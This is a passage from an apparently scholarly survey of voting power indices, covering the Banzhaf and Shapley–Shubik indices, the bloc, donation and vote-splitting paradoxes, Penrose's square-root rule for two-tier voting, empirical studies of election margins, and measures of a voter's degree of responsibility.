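With a 50% quota, the United States has a larger share of the power than of the votes, at the expense of everyone else. Its share of the power falls steeply as the quota rises. At 85%, the largest members all have about the same share, because a proposal can rarely pass if any one of them opposes it.

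Members' shares of power are closest to their shares of votes at a quota of 58% or 59%, depending on the measure of distance. At 58%, the United States has an index of 16.93%, and no member's index differs from its share of the votes by a factor of more than 1.03. Petróczy compares this with a formula by Olga Ruff, which adds one to the square root of the sum of the squared vote shares and halves the result. For the IMF, this gives a quota of 60.91%. Since members rarely agree to change the weights, Petróczy recommends paying more attention to the quota.

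A higher quota also makes it harder to pass proposals. If all members vote by coin toss, about half of all proposals pass at a 50% quota, but only 26% pass at 58% and 23% at 59%.

The index alone gives an incomplete picture of these changes. If we approximate the other members' total by a normal distribution, the United States is decisive in about three-quarters of votes at a 50% quota, about half at 58%, and fewer than one in ten thousand at 85%. Its index falls much less, from 23.26% to 2.90%. At 85%, the United States is also the only member with a veto, because it alone has more than 15% of the votes. It is decisive in every proposal that passes, so its power to prevent action, in Coleman's sense, is 1. Japan has the same index to two decimal places, but the other members can pass a proposal without Japan.

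### One large holder among many small ones

The two indices usually give similar results for small committees. They can differ greatly when one member has a large block of votes and the rest are spread among many small holders, as in some companies. Suppose the large holder has a share w of the votes, with w less than one half, and the quota is 50%. As the number of small holders grows, the large holder's Shapley–Shubik index approaches w/(1 − w), while her Banzhaf index approaches 1.

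Straffin's two assumptions explain both results. If everyone shares an unknown leaning p, about a fraction p of the small holders vote yes, which gives p(1 − w) of all the votes. The large holder is decisive when this total is below 1/2 but at least 1/2 − w. The values of p for which this is true form an interval of length

[1/2 − (1/2 − w)] / (1 − w) = w/(1 − w).

All values of p are equally likely, so this is her chance of being decisive. If w is 20%, she is decisive when p is between 0.375 and 0.625, a quarter of the time.

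If the small holders toss fair coins instead, almost exactly half of them vote yes. They then contribute about 40% of all votes, and the large holder's 20% determines whether the proposal passes. She is almost always decisive, and any particular small holder is almost never decisive. Petróczy calculated how quickly the indices approach their limits for a holder with 20%:

| Small holders | Large holder's Banzhaf index | Large holder's Shapley–Shubik index |
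|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.67% | 25.49% |
| 100 | 74.40% | 24.75% |
| 200 | 97.74% | 24.88% |
| 300 | 99.89% | 24.92% |

With 50 small holders, the large holder's Banzhaf measure is already 0.935, almost twice its index. Each small holder is decisive in only about 2% of votes, but the index divides the large holder's measure by the sum of all the holders' measures, and the 50 small ones together make up about half of that sum.

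Petróczy uses the Banzhaf index for the IMF because the economist Dennis Leech found that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to underestimate the influence of the largest member in bodies of this kind. His finding is a reason to doubt the Shapley–Shubik limit, w/(1 − w), but the Banzhaf limit is unrealistic too. The Banzhaf index approaches 1 for any positive w, even 1%, because it treats the small holders' votes as independent coin tosses, and a huge number of coin tosses almost always ends in a near tie. If 65% of the small holders voted the same way, they would outvote a holder with 20% of the votes, but the coin-toss assumption gives such a vote practically no chance.

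### Blocs and annexations

Common sense suggests that a member who takes over somebody else's votes cannot become weaker. *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power*, a 1995 article by Felsenthal and Machover, gave the name bloc paradox to cases where an index falls after such a takeover. Their simplest example had 13 voters. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, found one with 7, in which the largest member takes over the vote of one of the smallest:

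| | [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member's Banzhaf measure | 0.516 | 0.531 |
| Sum of all members' measures | 1.078 | 1.125 |
| Largest member's Banzhaf index | 0.478 | 0.472 |
| Largest member's Shapley–Shubik index | 0.524 | 0.533 |

Only the Banzhaf index falls. The largest member is decisive more often after the takeover, but so are the remaining one-vote members. Each of them is decisive only when the largest member and all the other one-vote members vote yes and the five-vote member votes no. This is twice as likely after the takeover because it depends on one fewer voter. The sum of all members' measures therefore grows faster than the largest member's measure, and her share of it shrinks.

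*Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) shows that the paradox cannot occur with the Banzhaf measure itself. When one voter takes over another's vote, the combined voter's measure is exactly the sum of the two original measures, which here is 33/64 + 1/64 = 34/64, or 0.531. Since no measure is negative, the annexer can never lose power. The paradox cannot occur with the Shapley–Shubik index either, although the combined voter's index is not, in general, the sum of the original two.

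The index can also mislead a member who is choosing whose votes to take over. In [9; 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], the first member can annex either the other three-vote member or the two-vote member. Aziz and colleagues found that the larger acquisition gives her a Banzhaf index of 0.400 and the smaller one 0.412. Her Banzhaf measure, as expected, is higher after the larger acquisition, at 0.500 compared with 0.438.

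Someone who annexes votes can use them as she likes, but members who form a bloc voluntarily still have their own opinions and need a rule for deciding how the bloc will vote. Felsenthal and Machover argue that each member should therefore compare the influence she had before joining with the influence she has through the bloc, which depends on that rule.

Suppose three members of a five-person group agree to vote together and to settle their common position by majority. Each was originally decisive in 0.375 of votes. The bloc has three of the five votes and controls every decision, so its measure is 1 and the two outsiders lose all their influence. Each member of the bloc is decisive within it half the time, which raises her influence to 0.5. All three gain, even though the bloc's measure is smaller than the sum of their original measures, 1.125.

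If only two members form a bloc, its measure is 0.75. If the bloc supports a proposal only when both partners do, each partner determines the bloc's vote half the time, so her influence is 0.75 × 1/2 = 0.375, the same as before. For the bloc of three, comparing the bloc's measure with the sum of its members' measures would have given the wrong answer.

### Giving votes away

Reversing the bloc example shows that a member can raise her Banzhaf index by giving away a vote. Suppose the second group in the table also has a seventh member with no vote, so its rule is [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0]. If the largest member gives this person one of her seven votes, the rule becomes [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The donor's Banzhaf index rises from 0.472 to 0.478, although her Banzhaf measure falls from 0.531 to 0.516 and her Shapley–Shubik index falls from 0.533 to 0.524.

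This is the donation paradox, which Felsenthal and Machover also introduced in 1995. They called the Banzhaf index "seriously flawed" because of such cases, which helps explain why they preferred the Shapley–Shubik index at the time. Holler and Napel (2004) report that neither the Shapley–Shubik index nor the Banzhaf measure has this paradox. The cases are a serious objection to using the Banzhaf index to divide a prize, since a member could receive more money by giving votes away, but they are not an objection to the Banzhaf measure.

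When several members' votes change at once, even the better-behaved indices can rise for a member who loses votes. The Council could have halved Luxembourg's weight by redistributing its votes from [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1] to [12; 5, 5, 5, 1, 0.5, 0.5]. If exactly two of the large members then voted yes together with Belgium and the Netherlands, they would have 11.5 votes, and Luxembourg's half vote would complete the 12. This happens in three of the 32 ways the other five members can vote, so Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure would have risen from 0 to 3/32 and its Shapley–Shubik index from 0 to 0.1.

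In 1978, Fischer and Schotter proved that in any voting body with enough members (seven, according to Petróczy), some reallocation of votes reduces a member's voting weight but raises its power. In their simulations, this happened in up to 30% of cases. Petróczy reports that it also happened at the IMF, where an amendment to the Fund's rules reduced the voting weight of 38 countries but raised their power on the Banzhaf index.

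### Quarrels

Brams and Marc Kilgour described how members might also gain power by refusing to vote together. In the three-member committee [3; 2, 1, 1], suppose that A and B quarrel and never support the same proposal. All three members can then no longer vote together, so the only winning groups are the chair with A and the chair with B. Both members of each group are decisive. The Banzhaf index of A and of B rises from 1/5 to 1/4, and the chair's becomes 1/2. If we also drop the two orderings in which A and B both join before the chair, A's Shapley–Shubik index rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

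Laruelle and Valenciano object that a quarrel changes how people vote, not the voting rule, so an index that depends only on the rule cannot describe it. They treat the rule and the probabilities of the voting patterns as separate inputs. The supposed benefit of quarrelling then depends on what A and B do instead of agreeing. If we remove the two patterns in which both vote yes and keep the other six equally likely, A's chance of being decisive rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and her success from 0.625 to 0.667. If A and B always take opposite sides, A's chance of being decisive stays at 1/4, but her success falls from 0.625 to 0.5.

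Laruelle and Valenciano also find that success and decisiveness never display the donation or bloc paradoxes, whatever the probabilities of the voting patterns.

### Splitting one voter into several

A member can also try to gain power by splitting her votes between two identities. A political party might split in two before an election, or a user of an online platform might open a second account. Aziz and colleagues study this for systems that pay members according to a power index. In each of their examples below, a member with two votes becomes two members with one vote each. The figures after the split are totals for both identities.

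| Rule before the split | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| [6; 2, 2, 2] | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| [5; 2, 2, 2] | 1/3 → 1/4 | 1/3 → 1/6 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| [4; 2, 2, 2] | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
| [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 5/17 → 1/3 | 2/5 → 1/3 | 5/16 → 5/16 |

In the first example, every member must agree both before and after the split. The split turns three equal members into four, so the person who controls two of them has half of the total instead of a third. In the last example, the Banzhaf index rises and the Shapley–Shubik index falls.

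When a member splits in two, the Banzhaf measures of the two parts always add up to her original measure, by the same equation that governs annexation. Her influence also stays the same if she casts both votes the same way, since the same groups of people can still pass a proposal. Splitting therefore benefits her only if something of value, such as money, depends on the index. The Shapley–Shubik index avoids the bloc and donation paradoxes, but it is as open to manipulation by splitting as the Banzhaf index.

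Aziz and colleagues prove that a member who splits in two can at most double her Banzhaf index and can multiply her Shapley–Shubik index by at most 2n/(n + 1), where n is the original number of members. The possible losses are larger. A split can divide the Shapley–Shubik index by as much as (n + 1)/2, and in one family of examples the loss in the Banzhaf index grows with the square root of the number of members.

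A member can lose influence by splitting her votes among several identities. In [6; 5, 5], both members must agree, and each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/2. If one of them splits into two identities with at least one vote each, her total falls to 1/3. If she splits into five identities with one vote each, it falls to 1/6. In both cases, the other member needs the support of only one of her identities to win.

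*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that when several large members all split their votes, their combined Shapley–Shubik index cannot exceed twice their share of the votes, however they split them. The Banzhaf index has no such limit because, as in the example of the large holder, someone with 1% of the votes can have a Banzhaf index close to 1 if the other holders are small and numerous enough.

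### How hard it is to find a profitable split

Aziz and colleagues prove that determining whether any profitable split exists is NP-hard for both indices, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with the same total. The numbers become the other members' weights, and the quota is set just above half of their total. The member who might split has so few votes that she matters only if some group of the others has exactly half. Splitting in two increases her index if such a group exists, and otherwise she is powerless however she splits. A fast way to tell whether she can gain by splitting would therefore also solve the partition problem quickly.

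Merging raises the same difficulty for both indices. Annexation does so only for the Banzhaf index, because it never lowers the annexer's Shapley–Shubik index.

These results concern the hardest cases, which have very large weights. When the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can try every way of splitting a member in two and calculate the indices each time. Aziz and colleagues tried every two-way split in randomly generated groups of 5 to 24 members, with weights averaging 200 and a random quota, and estimated the indices by sampling. They found at least one profitable split in more than 95.5% of experiments for the Shapley–Shubik index and more than 92.5% for the Banzhaf index.

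However, most splits were harmful. Fewer than 40% raised the Shapley–Shubik index and fewer than 45% raised the Banzhaf index, so a member who split her votes without calculating the effect would lose more often than gain. Aziz and colleagues conclude that computational difficulty offers little protection in practice, at least for groups like those they generated.

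## Single voters in large electorates

Most of the examples so far have had few enough voters for each to be decisive fairly often. In a national election with millions of voters, one person's chance of changing the result seems practically zero. Penrose's 1946 paper shows how to calculate it. If everyone votes as if by tossing a fair coin, a voter's chance of being decisive under simple majority falls only with the square root of the number of voters. Among a million voters, it is about 1 in 1,250. Penrose and others used this result to recommend how many votes countries should have in international bodies, but the result depends heavily on the coin-toss assumption.

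### Penrose's result

Let n be an odd number of voters with one vote each, and write n = 2m + 1. A voter is decisive when the other 2m voters split evenly, with m on each side. They can vote in 2²ᵐ ways, and (2m)!/(m! m!) of these are even splits, so

β = (2m)! / (m! m! 2²ᵐ).

For large m, Stirling's formula approximates m! by √(2πm)(m/e)ᵐ. When we substitute this for each factorial, the powers of m/e and of 2 cancel, which leaves

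β ≈ √(4πm) / (2πm) = 1/√(πm) ≈ √(2/(πn)), or about 0.80/√n.

The square root comes from the way coin tosses add up. The number of yes votes among the other voters is usually within about √n of half their number. An even split is therefore one of a range of likely totals whose width grows with √n. If the electorate becomes a hundred times larger, the chance of being decisive becomes ten times smaller.

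| Voters | Chance of being decisive (β) | Bits if she sees the other votes | Bits if she sees only the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 in 13 | 0.080 | 0.0046 |
| 1,000,001 | 1 in 1,250 | 0.00080 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000,001 | 1 in 12,500 | 0.000080 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The last column follows from the capacity formula for rules that treat yes and no alike, which is about β²/(2 ln 2) when β is small. Since β² is about 2/(πn), a voter who sees only the outcome has

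C ≈ 1/(πn ln 2), or about 0.46/n bits.

A single voter's empowerment falls in inverse proportion to the number of voters if she sees only the outcome, but to the square root of that number if she sees the other votes. Goal-attainment power with ζ = 1 is log₂(1 + β), or about 1.44β when β is small, so it also falls in inverse proportion to that square root.

### How the other voters behave

Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) point out in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that power indices ultimately depend on statistical models of voting, although they look like mathematical definitions. The choice of model changes the results moderately in a small committee, but it can change them by dozens of orders of magnitude in an electorate of 1,000,001 people.

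Suppose that everyone votes yes independently with a known probability p. The chance of an even split among the other 2m voters is then

β = [(2m)!/(m! m!)] pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ ≈ (1/√(πm)) × [4p(1 − p)]ᵐ.

When p is 0.5, the square bracket on the right is 1 and the result is Penrose's, about 8 in 10,000. When p is 0.51, the bracket is 4 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.9996. Raising this to the power m, which is 500,000, gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸⁷, and multiplying by 0.0008 gives a chance of about 10⁻⁹⁰.

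The chance is so small because the total of a million independent votes is very predictable. The share of yes votes has a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points, so an even split would be 20 standard deviations from the expected 51%. Even raising p from 0.5 to 0.501 reduces the chance from 1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 9,300.

Under Straffin's homogeneity assumption, which gives the Shapley–Shubik index, all voters share an unknown p. We average the chance of an even split over all values of p from 0 to 1:

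β = [(2m)!/(m! m!)] ∫ pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ dp = [(2m)!/(m! m!)] × [m! m!/(2m + 1)!] = 1/(2m + 1) = 1/n.

If every total of yes votes among the other 1,000,000 voters is equally likely, a single voter has about a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, because only one of the 1,000,001 possible totals is an even split. If she sees only the outcome, her empowerment is much smaller, at about 0.72/n² bits, where n is the number of voters, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ bits in this case.

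Neither a known p nor a completely unknown one describes an ordinary election. Before a referendum, a forecaster might expect 51% of people to vote yes, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If f is the probability density of the share of yes votes, the chance of an even split is about f(1/2)/n, because neighbouring totals differ by about 1/n of the vote. For a normal distribution with this mean and standard error,

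f(1/2) = [1/(0.03 √(2π))] × exp(−½ (0.01/0.03)²) = 13.3 × 0.946 = 12.6.

The chance is therefore 12.6/n, or about 1 in 80,000. The forecaster expects the same result as someone who knows that p is 0.51, but puts the voter's chance of being decisive about 85 orders of magnitude higher.

| Assumption about the other 1,000,000 voters | Chance of being decisive |
|---|---|
| Fair coins | 1 in 1,250 |
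| Each votes yes with probability 0.501 | 1 in 9,300 |
| Each votes yes with probability 0.51 | 1 in 10⁹⁰ |
| Forecast of 51% yes, standard error 3 points | 1 in 80,000 |
| Shared leaning, all values equally likely | 1 in 1,000,001 |

This sensitivity matters for an AI system that calculates people's influence from a model of their behaviour. With Heitzig and Potham's measure, adding a second version of success to the list of possible goals changed β only moderately in a five-person group. In an electorate of 1,000,001, the same addition reduces β from 8 in 10,000 to less than 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰.

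### Voting in two tiers

Penrose's result has had most of its practical influence on two-tier systems, in which citizens vote within a state or country that then casts a block of votes at a higher level. In US presidential elections, nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. In the Council of the European Union, each government votes for its whole country.

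A citizen changes the final outcome only if her vote changes her state's result and her state's block of votes changes the overall result. If all citizens vote by tossing fair coins, these two events are independent, so the probability that she changes the outcome is the product of their probabilities.

If a large federation has one state with 1 million voters and another with 4 million, a citizen is decisive within her state with probability 0.0008 in the smaller state and 0.0004 in the larger one. If each state's block of votes is proportional to its number of voters, the larger state has four times as many votes and is decisive about four times as often. Since its citizens are half as likely to change their state's result, they have about twice as much influence on the overall result as citizens of the smaller state. If the larger state has only twice as many votes, citizens of both states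 have about the same influence.

In general, if a state has n voters and a block of w votes, each of its citizens has a chance of being decisive that is proportional to

w/√n.

This is the same in every state if w is proportional to √n. Penrose concluded that a country of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a country of 4 million, not a hundred times as many. In June 2007, Poland proposed square-root weights for the Council of the European Union. Germany had about 200 times as many people as Malta and would have had about 14 times as many votes. The EU did not adopt the proposal.

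The calculation assumes that a state's chance of being decisive is proportional to its votes. This can be badly wrong in a small council, as in the Luxembourg example. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked this assumption for the US Electoral College, where blocks ranged from 3 to 54 of the 538 votes, and found that the approximation was within 10% for every state if all states vote at random.

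Banzhaf applied the same reasoning to the Electoral College and concluded that citizens of large states had too much voting power, even though small states have more electoral votes per person because every state receives two regardless of its size. In the 2000 election, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If the two states' blocks of electoral votes had been proportional to their numbers of voters, the square-root argument would have given a Californian about 6.2 (√38) times as much influence as a Vermonter. The two extra votes per state reduce this advantage but do not eliminate it.

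Penrose, and later Felsenthal and Machover, also used the winning margin to argue for square-root weights. When a state casts its whole block for the winning side, votes for the losing side cancel an equal number of votes for the winner, so the block represents only the difference. If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, the average difference is about 800 votes among 1 million voters and 1,600 among 4 million, so by this argument too, the larger state should have only twice as many votes. If the winning side instead led by the same percentage in both states, the difference would be four times as large in the larger state, and weights should be proportional to the number of voters.

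### Margins in real elections

Both arguments for square-root weights therefore hold only if percentage margins are smaller in larger electorates. If every voter chose by flipping a fair coin, the winner's average lead would be 0.08% of the vote among 1 million voters and 0.04% among 4 million. Gelman and colleagues tested this prediction on election results from the United States and Europe.

They began with presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 in all fifty states. For each state and year, they compared the difference between the two parties' shares of the vote with the number of voters, and fitted a curve of the form

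margin = c × nᵅ.

The exponent α should be −0.5 if votes are like fair coin flips, and 0 if percentage margins don't depend on electorate size. The best fit was −0.16. A more flexible curve, not restricted to a power of n, also showed only a weak relationship between margins and size.

Gelman and colleagues repeated the analysis for both chambers of US state legislatures from 1984 to 1990, the US House of Representatives from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate from 1988 to 1996 and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. They left out races in which the losing party received less than 10% of the vote. In every case, the best-fitting α was closer to 0 than to −0.5. They summarise all the results as roughly consistent with an α of −0.1, which would make the chance of being decisive proportional to 1/n⁰·⁹ and fair weights proportional to n⁰·⁹. They hesitate to recommend this exponent because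 proportional weights are close to it and easier to explain.

They attribute the results to swings in public opinion. A recession or a scandal changes many people's votes at once, across a town, a region or a whole country. If California were made up of 38 areas like Vermont that swung independently, local differences would largely cancel out, and a party's vote share would vary about a sixth as much in California as in Vermont. But a swing that affects the whole state doesn't cancel out, however many people live there.

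To test this explanation, Gelman and colleagues took the presidential vote in each congressional district and shifted each year's results so that the two parties were level nationally. They then assigned the districts to states at random, which removed any similarity between districts in the same state or region. In these simulated elections, the best-fitting α was −0.494, almost exactly the value for fair coins. The square-root relationship appears when the swings are removed, which is good evidence that the swings explain why real elections don't follow it.

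A separate analysis estimated a voter's chance of being decisive in each presidential election from 1952 to 1992, except 1968, when a third party won some states. It used forecasts based on information available two months before each election. The forecasts allowed for errors shared by the whole country or by a region, as well as errors in single states. The estimated chance varied little with the size of the voter's state. It was slightly higher on average in the smallest states, because even the smallest state has three electoral votes.

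Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional weights are "basically fair". James Snyder, Michael Ting and Stephen Ansolabehere had reached the same conclusion from a model of bargaining between legislators. The election data support only the weaker claim that proportional weights are fairer than square-root ones. If α is −0.16, as in the presidential elections, proportional weights would give a voter in a state the size of California about 1.8 times the influence of a voter in a state the size of Vermont. Square-root weights would instead favor the voter in the smaller state, who would have about 3.4 times as much influence as the voter in the larger one.

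Turnout complicates both recommendations. The n in these formulas is the number of people who vote, but constitutions usually assign weights by population, which includes children and non-citizens. If fewer people vote in one state, each person who does vote there has more influence. Gelman and colleagues accept this because those who vote also represent people who don't.

### The defence of a priori power

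*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) had already answered critics who called power indices unrealistic. The Banzhaf measure describes the part of a voter's influence that comes from the decision rule, and Felsenthal and Machover agree that it does not describe the influence of known voters on known issues. For example, from 1995 the four largest EU members had ten votes each in the Council of Ministers. The rule gave them equal a priori power, which Felsenthal and Machover compare to equality before the law. Nobody expected this to make them equally influential, since they differed in diplomatic skill, political strength and how much they cared about each issue.

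Felsenthal and Machover argue that we have to ignore everything else we know about the voters to isolate the effect of the voting rule. They therefore treat every pattern of votes as equally likely, following the principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Max Albert had objected that philosophers discredited this principle long ago. Felsenthal and Machover reply that it leads to contradictions only when there are infinitely many possibilities, whereas n voters have 2ⁿ voting patterns.

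Felsenthal and Machover also give a practical reason for ignoring preferences. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, they describe the decision rule as an "empty shell" and warn against designing a constitution around preferences that may soon change. Governments in the Council of Ministers are replaced, and two countries that disagree about fishing may agree about another issue.

Gelman and colleagues do not object to rules that ignore current politics. Voters in Utah and Massachusetts are rarely decisive because they are far from the national average, but nobody proposes giving those states extra electoral votes to compensate. However, Gelman and colleagues think an a priori model should be right on average. They found a similar relationship between electorate size and margins in every electoral system they examined, so it is not a passing political circumstance like Utah's preference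 for Republicans.

Dennis Leech defended treating all voting patterns as equally likely, arguing that every voter has the right to vote either way. Gelman and colleagues answered that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. For example, it can give people in the same town or state a higher chance of voting alike. Depending on how strong this tendency is, the chance of being decisive among n voters can be proportional to 1/√n, to 1/n or to something in between.

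This is a strong reply, and the principle of insufficient reason does not overcome it. Applied to patterns of votes, the principle treats each vote as an independent flip of a fair coin, but applied to the possible totals of yes votes, it gives each voter a 1/n chance of being decisive. Felsenthal and Machover can say that patterns are more basic than totals. That is a reason to define a benchmark in terms of patterns, but it is not evidence that millions of people will vote independently.

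Treating voters as fair coins provides a clear standard for comparing two decision rules without data on the voters. Election results cannot refute this standard, because it is a definition. But people who recommend square-root weights usually claim that these weights will give citizens of large and small countries equal influence, and election data count against that claim. Felsenthal and Machover also propose a priori power as the best long-term estimate of actual power when future issues and alliances are unknown. This is more plausible for a council of governments than for the citizens who elect them, because decades of election results already show how margins vary with the size of the electorate.

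### Estimates for actual elections

Researchers can avoid choosing a model by counting how often one vote has decided an election. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2003) counted the votes cast in US elections for candidates who tied or won by one vote. These made up one of every 89,000 votes in congressional elections and one of every 15,000 in state legislative elections. They also found that one-vote margins were less common in larger elections.

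These chances are much smaller than they would be if everyone voted by flipping a fair coin. Under that assumption, a chance of 1 in 15,000 would require about 143 million voters, far more than live in any state, and a chance of 1 in 89,000 would require about 5 billion. But Mulligan and Hunter's figures are averages over many districts, some close and some safe, so they do not give the chance in any particular district.

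*These 400 Elections Over 2 Years Show How 1 Voter Can Make a Difference* (Lucas, 2022) reports that the Public Interest Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, counted more than 400 US elections in 2021 and 2022 that ended in a tie or a one-vote win. Such results therefore happen regularly, but estimating the chance that one vote decides an election would require knowing how many elections took place and how many people voted in each.

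A very close election may lead to recounts and court disputes, as the presidential election in Florida did in 2000. Gelman and colleagues show that this hardly affects a voter's chance of changing the winner, although it may seem to prevent any single vote from being decisive. Suppose that in a narrow range around a tie, a party's chance of winning the dispute rises gradually from 0 to 1 as its true number of votes increases. One more vote then slightly improves the party's chance at every margin in the range, instead of changing the result with certainty at a single margin. These improvements add up to 1. Since all margins in the range are about equally likely, the voter's overall chance of changing the winner is still about f(1/2)/n.

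There have been too few US presidential elections for counting past ties to be of much use, but forecasts provide another method. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used forecasts for each state, based on the latest polls, a week before the 2008 election. In the published version (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012), a voter's chance of being decisive is the probability that a candidate needs her state to win the Electoral College, multiplied by the probability that the state's vote is tied in that case.

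The words "in that case" matter because state results tend to move together. If the national election is close enough for Utah's electoral votes to decide it, Utah will almost certainly vote Republican by a wide margin. Multiplying the overall probability of a tie in Utah by the overall probability that Utah decides the election would therefore overstate a Utah voter's influence.

A voter's chance of deciding the election was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million. The national average was 1 in 60 million. If everyone voted by flipping a fair coin, a voter in a direct national election with 100 million voters would have a 1 in 12,500 chance, almost 5,000 times higher than this average. The 1/n formula would give 1 in 100 million, which is much closer. The comparison is only rough, since neither formula accounts for the Electoral College.

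The estimate for 2008 also does not apply to other years. The national vote was not close in 1984 or 1996, so a state's electoral votes could hardly have changed the result, and forecasts for those elections would have given most voters a much smaller chance of casting the deciding vote. The decision rule was essentially the same in all three elections, so each voter's a priori power was too, apart from changes in the states' populations and electoral votes.

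## Does a vote that changes nothing carry influence?

In most votes, the winning side has more votes than it needs. Suppose that 100 tenants vote on a new roof, which needs 51 votes, and approve it by 60 to 40. If any one tenant had voted the other way, the proposal would still have passed. This suggests an odd argument:

1. A person influences an outcome only if she could have changed it by acting differently.
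2. No single tenant could have changed the outcome of this vote.
3. Therefore, no single tenant influenced it.

Yet the tenants, and nobody else, decided the matter. This is strange but not contradictory, because a group can do what none of its members does alone. In *Freedom, Power, and Success*, Braham (2004) imagines four people, one of whom needs the consent of two others to do something. If all three others refuse, they prevent her together, but no single refusal prevents her, because she would still be one consent short if one of them agreed.

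### What one tenant could have changed

The second premise assumes that the other 99 votes would have stayed the same. This is reasonable if the tenants vote secretly and at the same time. But if nine others vote yes only because they follow one tenant's lead, her switch would change ten votes and defeat the proposal. Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, therefore suggest including the causal effects of her vote when asking what would have happened if she had voted differently.

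If a voter switched her vote, votes that merely share a common cause with hers would not change. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a boss who threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, so nobody does. If a worker had voted for it, this might have been because the boss had made no threat, in which case everyone else would have voted for it too. But that does not mean she had the power to bring in the union with the others. To find out what her vote could do, we have to keep the past as it was, including the threat, and change only her vote.

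The premise also concerns a vote whose result we already know. Before the vote, if the other 99 tenants were equally likely to vote yes or no, each tenant had about an 8% chance of being decisive. The argument shows only that the other votes did not split in a way that made hers decisive, not that she lacked this chance.

### Degrees of responsibility

The first premise is more controversial. In 2004, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed that a vote can help cause an outcome even if switching it alone would change nothing. It is enough that the vote would become decisive if some of the other votes changed. If N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change, the voter's degree of responsibility is

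1/(N + 1).

In a vote of 6 to 5, every vote on the winning side is decisive, so N is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. In a vote of 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one voter became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. For a tenant who voted for the roof, nine others would have to switch, so her degree is 1/10. Tenants who voted against it have a degree of 0.

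These numbers add up to 6 in the vote of 6 to 5 but to less than 2 in the vote of 11 to 0, so they are not shares of a total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they don't behave like probabilities either. They measure how far a vote was from being decisive, and engineers can use them to measure a machine's safety margin. If each component has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the machine's working, the machine can survive any two failures at once. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure agrees qualitatively with how people assign responsibility.

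Calculating a person's degree of responsibility requires knowing how everyone acted. For someone who acts without knowing this, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is her expected degree of responsibility given what she believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern say that neither number is enough to determine moral responsibility, which also depends on people's intentions and alternatives.

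The same calculation works for a vote. Suppose A votes yes in the committee [3; 2, 1, 1] and expects the others to toss coins. If the chair votes yes and B votes no, A is decisive, and her degree of responsibility for the proposal's passing is 1. If both vote yes, her degree of responsibility is 1/2. Each case has probability 1/4, so her expected responsibility is 3/8. Her Banzhaf measure is only 1/4, because it counts the case where all three vote yes as zero.

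Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, distinguish a voter's responsibility for a proposal that has passed from the voter's influence. They measure responsibility with Coleman's power to prevent action, which is a member's chance of being decisive given that the proposal passes. If three people all vote yes, each has a responsibility of 1/2 under majority rule and 1 under unanimity, where any of them could have stopped the proposal.

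Felsenthal and Machover consider two ways of counting the groups that could have passed the proposal. The first includes every group that could win under the rule, and the second includes only winning groups made up entirely of people who voted yes. For a tenant who supported the roof, the first gives about 0.09 and the second about 0.71. A disadvantage of the first is that her figure is the same whether the proposal passes by 51 to 49 or by 100 to 0.

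### The recursive measure

Other researchers have used votes like the tenants' to criticise the Banzhaf measure. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh discusses the same three-member committee. When all three members vote no, none of them is decisive, so the Banzhaf measure counts nobody as having exercised power. But the three votes clearly caused the proposal to fail. Abizadeh compares them to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Each helps to kill him, although either shot alone would have killed him.

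Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, give each voter an efficacy between 0 and 1 in every voting pattern. A decisive voter has efficacy 1, and a voter on the losing side has efficacy 0. For a voter who is on the winning side but not decisive, we take each pattern that results from switching a single winning vote, her own included, and keep those with the same outcome. Her efficacy in the original pattern is the average of her efficacies in the patterns we kept. The definition is recursive because calculating one efficacy may require calculating others first.

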